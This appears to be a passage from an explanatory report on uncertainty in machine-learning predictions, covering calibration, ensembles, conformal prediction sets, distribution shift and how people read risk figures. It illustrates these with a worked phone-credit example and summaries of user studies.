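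The experiment included only three analysts, all who were available for the job, so the results may not apply to other workplaces. The order of the conditions may also have mattered, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the useless ones came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. But the experiment shows that a benefit in a simplified test can disappear under realistic conditions, even with the same people.

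Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise earlier studies, including those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bell and Bansal, for using simplified tasks or participants without expertise. The second criticism is a little unfair to Bell and colleagues, who recruited people working in education and property. It also applies less to decisions about ordinary people. A phone applicant has no expertise in credit, so members of the public are the right participants for studies of letters to applicants.

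Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery when they had a model with SHAP explanations. But the researchers compared this only with the doctors' unaided judgement, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model's predictions rather than the explanations.

Furby and colleagues also tested their adjustable network on 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor judged whether ten skin conditions were malignant, and the network was right about seven of the ten. Doctors agreed with the network's diagnosis 82% of the time when they didn't adjust the features it had identified, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that adjusting the features brought the doctors' trust closer to the network's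 accuracy of 70%. But doctors may have adjusted the features mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, and agreeing with a model 70% of the time is useful only if those are the cases it gets right. The doctors' own diagnoses were about 78% accurate whether or not they adjusted the features.

In interviews, the fraud analysts said it would have helped them more to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and to have the software use the explanations to bring the relevant details to the front of the screen. They also pointed out that at work they learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment didn't allow. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that researchers should study this kind of learning explicitly, since people may need time to learn when to follow a model.

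## How a model's uncertainty is measured and checked

In most of these experiments, explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. An uncertainty estimate addresses that problem directly by giving the probability that a prediction is wrong. The phone company's 27% is an estimate of this kind. Before relying on it, people need to know whether about 27 in 100 such applicants default. They also need to know the source of the uncertainty, which determines whether the company could reduce it.

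### Noise in the cases and gaps in the data

Even if the phone company's table were perfectly accurate, it would be uncertain whether the applicant will pay, because two facts about a person aren't enough to determine that. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice), which comes from noise or missing information in the cases themselves, so more examples of the same kind don't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which model is right, and it shrinks as more data is collected.

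*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives an everyday example of each kind of uncertainty. Someone who measures a table several times with a ruler gets slightly different results, and the tenth measurement is as noisy as the first. A model trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will fail on many cats, but more pictures of cats will improve it.

The phone company has both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose it has records on 1,000 past customers, 80 of whom had a missed payment and high debt, and about 27% of those 80 defaulted. With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 37%. That range includes the company's 20% threshold, so the company can't be sure that it should refuse these applicants. With 100,000 records, it would have 8,000 such customers and a range of 26% to 28%. The epistemic uncertainty would be almost gone, but the company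 still couldn't tell which applicants would be among the 73 or so in every 100 who pay.

The company needs new kinds of information to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. A model given only debts would predict 11% for everyone with high debt, however many customers it learned from. Adding payment history splits that group into people at 27% and people at 7%. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what information the model uses. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes this point with a coin toss, which people normally treat as random, although someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance.

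### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Almost any classifier can express aleatoric uncertainty, since its output is a probability. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, an analyst has to compare several models that all fit the data. One way is to build an ensemble, a set of models trained on different samples of the records or from different random starting points, and compare their predictions for the same person. The table shows two possible ensembles for the phone applicant.

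| Predicted chance of default from five models | Average | Standard deviation | Models that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%, 27%, 27%, 27%, 28% | 27% | 0.6 points | 5 of 5 |
| 9%, 15%, 27%, 38%, 46% | 27% | 13.8 points | 3 of 5 |

A letter that gave only the average would hide the difference between them. A standard formula divides the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, measured as variance, into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

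m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is each model's prediction and m is the average prediction. The total on the left is 0.197 for both ensembles. The variance of p, the epistemic part, is almost zero for the first ensemble and 0.019 for the second, or about a tenth of the total. The company would refuse the applicant today in both cases, because both averages are above the 20% threshold. But more records of similar customers could change the second prediction a lot, perhaps bringing it below the threshold, and would hardly change the first.

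An ordinary ensemble counts all its models equally. Bayesian methods give more weight to models that predicted the records well. Suppose an analyst initially considers default rates of 10% and 30% equally plausible for applicants like this one, then sees three of ten such customers default. That result is about 4.6 times as likely if the rate is 30%, so the weights become 82% for the higher rate and 18% for the lower one. The prediction is the weighted average, about 26%. A full Bayesian method does this for every possible version of a model. Analysts cannot do this calculation exactly for neural networks, so they approximate it. Bhatt and colleagues ranked ensembles among the best ways to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks, but also among the most computationally demanding, because they require training and running several models.

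The models in an ensemble can agree and still all be wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, showed this with an ensemble of neural networks that failed to learn a steep curve from data with almost no noise. Because the networks made similar mistakes, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, and the method treated their errors as noise in the data. In the phone company's case, five additive models without a pair term could all agree on 33% for the applicant when the right figure is 27%. Jiménez and colleagues also point out that models that differ only in their random starting points don't show how the predictions would change with different records.

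In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to dividing uncertainty into these two kinds. They show that researchers have used each term for several different quantities, and that popular estimates of these quantities can be highly inaccurate. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss from getting it wrong. An organisation can still treat disagreement among the models in an ensemble as a warning, but a prediction may be wrong even when they agree.

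### Calibration and its error measure

Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and what happens. To judge it, an analyst has to group many borrowers with similar predictions and count how many defaulted, because a single borrower either repays or defaults, and that one outcome can't show whether the stated probability was right.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

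error = sum over all bins of: (share of predictions in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

For 1,000 predictions in three bins, the calculation could look like this:

| Stated confidence | Number of predictions | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

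The expected calibration error is 0.055, so the model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel out underconfidence in another. If the model had been right 90% of the time in the middle bin, its overall accuracy of 84% would almost match its average confidence of 83.5%, but the error would still be 0.055.

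The measure is less reliable than reporting it to three decimal places suggests. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes it as biased and highly sensitive to the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the same model gets a lower error when the analyst tests it on more cases.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an extreme example, adapted here to credit. Suppose half of all customers always pay and half never do, and a model predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone. Its calibration error is zero. If the model instead predicts 49% for those who pay and 51% for those who don't, its predictions become slightly more useful, but the error jumps to 0.49 because nobody in the 49% group defaults and everybody in the 51% group does. With an odd number of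 equal bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the error returns to zero. Gopalan and Hu therefore recommend measures that change only slightly when the predictions do.

An average can also hide an error that affects one group. If the phone company's original table is accurate, the scorecard's calibration error is only about 0.009, but almost all of it comes from applicants with high debt alone, whose risk the scorecard understates. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall, and it takes more data to achieve.

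The company can check its predictions of 2%, 7% and 12% against whether those customers later pay, but it can't check the 27% because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have paid. To find out, it would have to accept some of them as a test.

### Why calibration is not enough

A model that predicts 6.8% for every applicant is perfectly calibrated, because 6.8% of all applicants default. But it is useless because it can't distinguish between applicants. A useful model must also be sharp, meaning its predictions spread out from the average towards 0% and 100%.

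The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a payment). Lower scores are better. The model that predicts 6.8% for everyone scores 0.063, and the phone company's table scores 0.059. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and no model using only these two facts can do better than an accurate table.

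The Brier score is a proper score, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For an applicant whose true risk is 27%, stating 27% gives an expected score of 0.197, while stating 10% gives a worse 0.226. A proper score is therefore good for comparing two models on the same cases. It is harder to interpret alone because, as Gopalan and Hu point out, a bad score could result from a poor model or from outcomes that are inherently hard to predict.

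### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They suggested this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. This added confidence doesn't make it more accurate on new cases.

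Guo and colleagues recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number, T. When T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together, so the network becomes less confident. With only two possible answers, the formula is:

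log(new odds) = log(old odds) / T

An analyst chooses T by testing different values on past cases left out of training and keeping the one whose probabilities best fit the outcomes. For the 1,000 predictions in the calibration table, assuming two possible answers, the best value is about 1.39. It lowers 95% confidence to 89%, 80% to 73% and 60% to 57%. The expected calibration error on these predictions falls from 0.055 to 0.018. It doesn't reach zero because a single value of T can't correct two groups without also changing the third, which was already right.

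In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on photographs in 100 categories, the method cut a network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes it as still the most popular method for this purpose and traces the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. According to the same paper, if the set of test cases is so small that the network happens to get all of them right, the best-fitting T is zero, which would make the network completely certain of everything. An analyst can prevent this by keeping T at 1 or above.

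Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so it doesn't affect a network's accuracy. It can still change the phone company's decisions, because the company refuses people at a 20% chance of default rather than 50%. A T of 1.39 would raise a 15% chance to 22%, so the company would refuse an applicant it used to accept. Pulling predictions towards 50% is also a poor correction when the event is rare, because it raises nearly all the predictions. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant, which can keep the average prediction at 6.8%.

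### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction reports uncertainty as a prediction set, a list of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 past customers and an error rate of 10%, the phone company would follow these steps:

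1. Take 99 customers whose outcomes are known and whose records the model did not use in training.
2. Score each customer as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Someone with a 2% predicted chance of default scores 0.02 if they paid and 0.98 if they defaulted.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th.
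4. For a new applicant, calculate a score for each possible outcome, and list every outcome that scores no higher than the 90th score.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The set then includes every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. The refused applicant has a 73% chance of repaying and a 27% chance of defaulting, so their set contains both "repays" and "defaults". The set for an applicant with a 12% chance of defaulting contains only "repays".

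The method works because the new applicant's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores and itself, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces higher scores, which lead to longer lists. A 90th score of 0.85 would be a bad sign, because it means that ten of the 99 customers had outcomes to which the model gave a probability of at most 15%. If the company's table were accurate, only about five would.

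With an accurate model, the 90% target is too easy to meet. The 90th score would typically be 0.27, so only outcomes with a probability of at least 73% would enter the set. Every applicant, including the refused one, would get "repays" alone. These sets would be right for 93.2% of people, which meets the target, but the company couldn't use them to distinguish between applicants. If the company had many more records and chose an error rate of 5%, the cut-off would be 0.73. The refused applicant would again get both answers, and everyone else would get "repays".

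Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. The sets would contain the right answer for all the applicants with both problems but for only 88% of those with just a missed payment. Only 32% of the customers who go on to default would have "defaults" in their set. Overall coverage can be 90% when the sets contain the right answer for 95% of people in a group that makes up four-fifths of the population and for only 70% of everyone else.

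Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the same coverage rate for every individual without making assumptions about the data. A prediction set also gives no reasons, so an applicant who receives "repays or defaults" can't tell which facts made the case doubtful or whether one of them is a clerical error.

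### Coverage for groups

An average can hide poor coverage in one group, so recent research has concentrated on checking and improving coverage group by group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease will progress. These forecasts are numerical, so the prediction set is a range of values. The paper compared two standard methods, one with a single cut-off for all patients and one with a separate cut-off for each group. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and target rate, a standard method fell short of the target for that group, although coverage across all patients met it.

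Patients with severe symptoms are harder to forecast, so a range that is wide enough for most people is too narrow for them. In one dataset, ranges based on a single cut-off for all patients were meant to cover 95% of visits, but they covered only 87.5% of visits by patients with severe symptoms. More data doesn't solve this problem, but a separate cut-off for the group can.

Separate cut-offs fail when a group is small. With nine past cases, even a cut-off set at the highest score covers a new case only nine times in ten, and a 95% target requires at least 19 cases. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, a single cut-off covered 95.6% of visits, while separate cut-offs covered only 57.8%. Zhong and colleagues combined group cut-offs with methods for pooling scarce data, which brought coverage to 95.0% for the patients with severe symptoms and 93.3%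 for those with the gene variant. The ranges became much wider, and each of these figures comes from at most 45 visits.

For the phone company, the 19-case minimum is manageable. People with both problems make up 8% of applicants, so the company would need about 240 applicant records to calculate a separate 95% cut-off for them. It would need far more for a small minority within that group.

Someone also has to decide which groups to check. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) improves coverage without naming sensitive groups in advance, and *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) searches automatically for groups with poor coverage. The second paper acknowledges that groups found this way can be harder to interpret than groups defined by ordinary features. This is a drawback for a regulator, who may need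 to say exactly whom the company has served badly. Equal coverage also may not lead to equal treatment. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomised trials in which equal coverage produced unequal results once people used the prediction sets to make decisions.

### When the data change

Calibration and conformal prediction assume that new cases resemble the old ones. A change in the mix of people is enough to break the guarantee, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. If the group with 70% coverage grows from a fifth of the population to half, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

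Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested a much larger change. Five models learned to detect chronic kidney disease from data on 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On held-out patients from the same dataset, the models separated sick from healthy patients perfectly. Their prediction sets, which were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, did so for 80% to 98%. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease. The prediction sets contained the right answer for between 21% and 25% of these patients, and the calibration error rose from at most 0.022 to at least 0.68.

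One of the models, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 23.7% of them, the same accuracy it would get by declaring everyone sick. A model can therefore have excellent results on one population and give useless uncertainty estimates on another, and a doctor could not have seen the problem from the prediction sets alone. The test doesn't show what usually happens when a model moves to a new hospital, because Eniolade intended it to be harsh and seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston records.

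Several methods are meant to restore the guarantee. If an organisation knows how its new cases differ from the old ones, it can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If the change is gradual, the organisation can give more weight to recent cases. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes both approaches. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that tracks how far actual coverage has drifted from the target, to detect changes and recalculate the cut-off.

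These repairs need recent cases with known outcomes, which are often scarce. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their tactics and labelling new cases is slow. The phone company would have to wait months to learn who had defaulted. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a method that recovers some of the lost coverage without new outcomes, but its prediction sets are larger.

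*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that if the data may change in unknown ways, no procedure can keep its guarantee while giving ranges of limited size. Similarly, for a yes-or-no question, only a set containing both answers is always safe. A company that promises 90% coverage is therefore relying on its customers not having changed much, and it should report how recently it checked this.

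### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated probability lets an organisation choose its threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the phone company 1 unit and a default costs C units. For an applicant with a chance of default p, accepting has an expected cost of p × C and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when:

p > 1 / (1 + C)

A 20% threshold therefore means the company treats a default as four times as costly as a wrongful refusal. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants at those costs.

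| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Defaults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0 | 68 | 272 |
| Refuse above 20% | 58.4 | 46.4 | 244 |
| Refuse above 10% | 164 | 32 | 292 |

Lowering the threshold to 10% would be worse than accepting everyone. It would make sense only if a default cost about nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. A regulator can use the same formula in reverse to work out the cost ratio implied by the company's threshold, and ask whether that ratio is reasonable. The ratio probably leaves out the harm to the applicant of going without a phone.

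Gopalan and Hu prove that people who base their decisions only on calibrated predictions can do no better than to act as if the predictions were true. This holds whatever their costs are, so a bank and a phone company could use the same risk estimates with different thresholds. It fails if the predictions aren't calibrated. If a default costs a bank 4 units and refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs 1, the bank would refuse applicants with a 27% predicted risk of default. But if only 18% of them would really default, refusing 100 of them would cost 82 units and accepting them would cost 72.

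An organisation can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Guo and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic network should hand over to doctors when its confidence is low. But the most doubtful cases aren't always the ones with a probability near 50%. At the phone company's costs, refusing someone with a 50% chance of default is clearly right, and the closest decision is at 20%, where accepting and refusing have the same expected cost. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend the kind of measure used here, the expected cost of the best decision. It is 0.73 units for the refused applicant, 0.48 for someone with only a missed payment, and 0.28 or less for everyone else. If a review cost 0.5 units and always revealed who would pay, the company should review only the 80 applicants in every 1,000 who have both problems.

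An employee who sees only the same two facts as the model can't improve on an accurate estimate of 27%. The review is worthwhile only if the employee can learn something new, such as a mistake in the record.

Deciding which cases to pass to a person also depends on calibration. Bhatt and colleagues describe a medical system that consults a doctor whenever it estimates a more than 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident system would waste the doctor's time on cases it would have got right, and an overconfident one would handle cases it should have passed on. The model in the calibration table is overconfident. Under the same rule, it would not pass on the 500 predictions in which it has 95% confidence. The organisation would expect 25 mistakes among them and get 50.

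## How people read and use uncertainty estimates

A calibrated probability helps people only if they read it correctly and can act on it. Most evidence on how people read probabilities comes from medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis, but there is little reason to think people read probabilities from a machine-learning model differently.

### Numbers and their denominators

Many people struggle with simple comparisons of risk. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment with 513 Americans and 534 Germans from nationally representative samples. The researchers split participants into two groups by their scores on a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities. Participants then read about an invented heart drug. In one version, 80 of 800 patients without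 the drug had died, compared with 5 of 100 patients who took it.

The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but 71% of people with low numeracy and 25% of those with high numeracy overestimated the benefit. They probably compared 80 deaths with 5 and ignored the sizes of the two groups, a mistake called denominator neglect. When the larger group took the drug, 67% of people with low numeracy underestimated its benefit. Only exact answers counted as correct, but the direction of the errors fits denominator neglect.

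Readers could make the same mistake with the phone company's figures. For every 1,000 applicants, the company refuses about 22 who would have defaulted and accepts about 46 who do default. Someone who compares 46 with 22 could conclude that the company refuses the safer group. In fact, 27% of the refused group would default, compared with 5% of the accepted group.

The framing of a figure also affects the impression it gives. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues note that the 25% reduction in breast cancer deaths from screening is a drop from 4 to 3 in every 1,000 women. The phone company could also correctly tell the applicant that they have a 27% chance of default, a 73% chance of paying, or four times the average risk of default.

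*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how the presentation of a single probability affects the way people read it. The review found that people's perception of a probability changes with whether the outcome is described as a gain or a loss, whether the probability is written as "1 in X", and whether an anecdote is added. The evidence that format changes people's behavior is much weaker.

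### What "very likely" means

A company could describe the risk in words instead of numbers, but people disagree widely about what the words mean. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of the officials who had approved the report asked the others what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

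Some organisations have tried to solve this by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities of 90% to 100%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. But when Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC had meant, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*. Intelligence analysts, who use such terms at work, put "very likely" at 83% on average, according to *Verbal probabilities*.

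Publishing definitions of words such as "likely" does little to help readers interpret them as intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving readers the IPCC's table for converting words to probabilities brought their interpretations only slightly closer to the table. No single definition would suit everyone. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* points out that one person may consistently use "likely" for anything above 50% and another for anything above 75%.

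Words are also too coarse for many decisions. Expert scales usually call a probability of 30% or less "unlikely", which covers all four groups in the phone company's table. The company would have to describe the applicant it refused as unlikely to default, just like the people it accepted.

Readers may overestimate a risk when it is described without numbers. In an experiment, *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people who read only words gave higher and less accurate risk estimates than people who read words and numbers together. The difference was largest for rare side effects. Low numeracy is therefore a poor reason to leave out numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty* adds that numeracy tests mostly use abstract calculations, without the context that helps people get a sense of what a number means.

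### Frequencies and icon arrays

Even a precise number can be ambiguous if it isn't clear what it refers to. *Communicating Uncertainty* gives the example of a 70% chance of rain. People understand the 70%, but some think it means rain will fall for 70% of the day or over 70% of the area. In the United States, it means a 70% chance of a measurable amount of rain at the weather station.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, therefore recommends naming the group and the period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" is clearer than "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The phone company could write, "Of every 100 applicants with a missed payment in the last year and debts above twice their monthly income, we expect 27 not to pay." This wording also makes clear that the figure describes a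 group of applicants who share those two facts, and isn't a judgement of the applicant's character.

Frequencies, such as 27 in 100, help most when people have to combine several probabilities. In one study in *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of people solved a problem when it was stated in frequencies, compared with 14% when it was stated in probabilities. In a second study, where the figures didn't match people's experience, only 9% and 2% solved it. When people only have to read a single figure, a percentage of a named group is just as clear as a frequency, according to the guide for decision aids.

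An icon array shows a frequency as a picture, for example 100 small figures with 27 shaded. It shows the whole group, so it should reduce denominator neglect. In the heart-drug experiment, when the groups differed in size, adding icon arrays cut the share of wrong answers from 74% to 42% among people with low numeracy, and from 26% to 15% among the others. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues also report that arrays helped Polish immigrants in the UK, particularly when the text was in English rather than Polish. The benefit depends on graph literacy, a person's ability to read charts.

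Those experiments compared icon arrays with numbers alone, so they don't show that arrays are better than other pictures. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* finds little evidence that they are, and cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. The array also has to include the unshaded figures, because showing only the people affected makes a risk look larger. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* bases the conclusion in its title on the same review as Ancker and colleagues, although the review's criteria excluded many good studies of how people use such displays.

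### Intervals around a forecast

When a model predicts a quantity, such as a price or a number of patients, its uncertainty usually appears as an interval, drawn on a chart as a band around the forecast line. *Communicating Uncertainty*, from the Winton Centre at Cambridge, summarises the centre's experiments with four kinds of band on charts of British migration and unemployment, ranging from a plain block of colour to a "fuzzy" band that fades towards the edges. People rated the charts with bands as harder to understand, but they answered questions about them just as accurately. None of the designs, including the fuzzy ones, helped members of the public realise that values near the middle of the band were more likely than values near its edge.

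Professionals can misread bands too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses). The tool forecast a ward's staffing needs and absences over the next 30 days. In one version, a band showed the range of likely values for each day, and an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

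Participants had to name the days that met certain descriptions. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong or missed days. With the bands on screen, participants averaged 0.94 for finding the days when the roster needed changing, but only 0.38 for finding the days with the least uncertain demand forecast and 0.31 for the days with the most uncertain absence forecast.

The common mistake was to judge uncertainty by how high the band was on the chart instead of how wide it was. If the forecast is 9 to 11 nurses on Monday and 4 to 8 on Tuesday, Monday's band is higher, but Tuesday's forecast is more uncertain. People made this mistake even after reading the explanation. Another version also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. With it, the score for absences rose to 0.50, but the score for demand fell to 0.28. Everyone used this version last, so practice may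 explain the improvement on absences.

Some participants who understood the band didn't know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for extra staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend three changes, which they haven't tested: building such advice into the display, giving worked examples, and replacing the band with a written warning when uncertainty passes a set level.

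They also suggest trying displays based on frequencies, such as dot plots for quantities. A dot plot could show a forecast of the number of nurses needed as 20 dots, each standing for a 1-in-20 chance. A ward manager with eight nurses could then count the dots above eight, and three such dots would mean a 15% chance of being short-staffed. Counting dots avoids the confusion between height and width, but the nurse study tested only bands, so it offers no evidence that dots would work better.

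### Whether uncertainty lowers trust

Organisations may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. The Winton Centre tested this in online experiments with many people in the UK, who read statements on topics such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Adding a numerical range had almost no effect on their trust in the figure or its source, but adding only a vague statement that the figure might be uncertain could lower trust. Studies of COVID-19 statistics in 12 countries gave similar results.

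In the nurse study, participants' confidence in their own decisions fell from 5.00 on a seven-point scale without bands to 3.94 with them, but their scores on a trust questionnaire didn't change significantly. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in trust. Feeling less sure can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but these participants often misread which forecasts were uncertain, and their confidence didn't predict how well they did.

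The Winton Centre's results are the stronger evidence, but they concern public statistics. A person who learns that they were refused because of an uncertain prediction has more reason to object than someone reading a statistic about tigers. If the phone company has too few records to be sure that the true default rate is above its 20% threshold, the applicant would be right to trust the decision less.

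### A randomised trial of prediction sets

Prediction sets give people a list of possible answers instead of a number. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists help people in a preregistered trial with three tasks. In the first, people saw a photograph of an everyday object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 labels. In the second, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they sorted a name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 types, such as athlete, company or body of water.

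Each of the 450 participants did one task under one condition. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Participants practised on 20 examples and learned the correct answer after every choice. Those with a list were also told how often it contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues matched this rate between the two kinds of list on past data, so that the comparison would show the effect of varying the length.

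The table gives the results. An effect size of 1 means that the average accuracies of two groups differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores varied.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top-three list contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
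| Average length of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of top-three list compared with no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p = 0.00005) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
| Effect of conformal set compared with no help | 0.8 (p = 0.00005) | 1.0 (p < 0.0001) | 1.0 (p < 0.0001) |
| Effect of conformal set compared with top-three list | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p = 0.0008) |

People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists on every task, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a repeat of the emotions task, a less efficient method produced longer sets, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

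Conformal sets didn't consistently save time. People sorted names significantly faster with them than with either alternative, but their speed didn't differ significantly on the other tasks, and people with no help were fastest on the emotion task.

On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On photographs, even people without help were more accurate than the model. A model's weaknesses could also make its users less accurate. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

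These models date from 2024 or earlier. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced the photograph model with a weaker one that was right 61.1% of the time, conformal sets helped people much less. A better model produces more sets with only one answer, so sets from today's models might help people more, but the model alone would also be harder to beat.

The trial is good evidence that a list whose length reflects uncertainty is more useful than a list of fixed length. It can't separate the benefit of knowing the uncertainty from the benefit of a shorter list, because the conformal sets provided both. It also had no group that saw the model's top answer with a probability, which is the obvious alternative. A shortlist is most useful when there are many possible answers. The phone company's question has only two, so a set containing both doesn't rule out either one.

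### No single best way to use a set

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Unlike a probability, a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. People have to estimate that themselves before they can weigh how bad each mistake would be, and they can reasonably reach different estimates.

Suppose three employees receive the set "repays or defaults" for the phone applicant, but not the 27%. They know that the company uses a 20% threshold and considers a default four times as costly as a wrongful refusal.

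| How the employee reads the set | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the listed answers as equally likely | The chance of default is 50%, above the threshold | Refuse |
| Relies on the usual rate | The set rules nothing out, so the chance is still the average 6.8% | Accept |
| Avoids the worst outcome | Accepting could cost 4 units and refusing at most 1 | Refuse |

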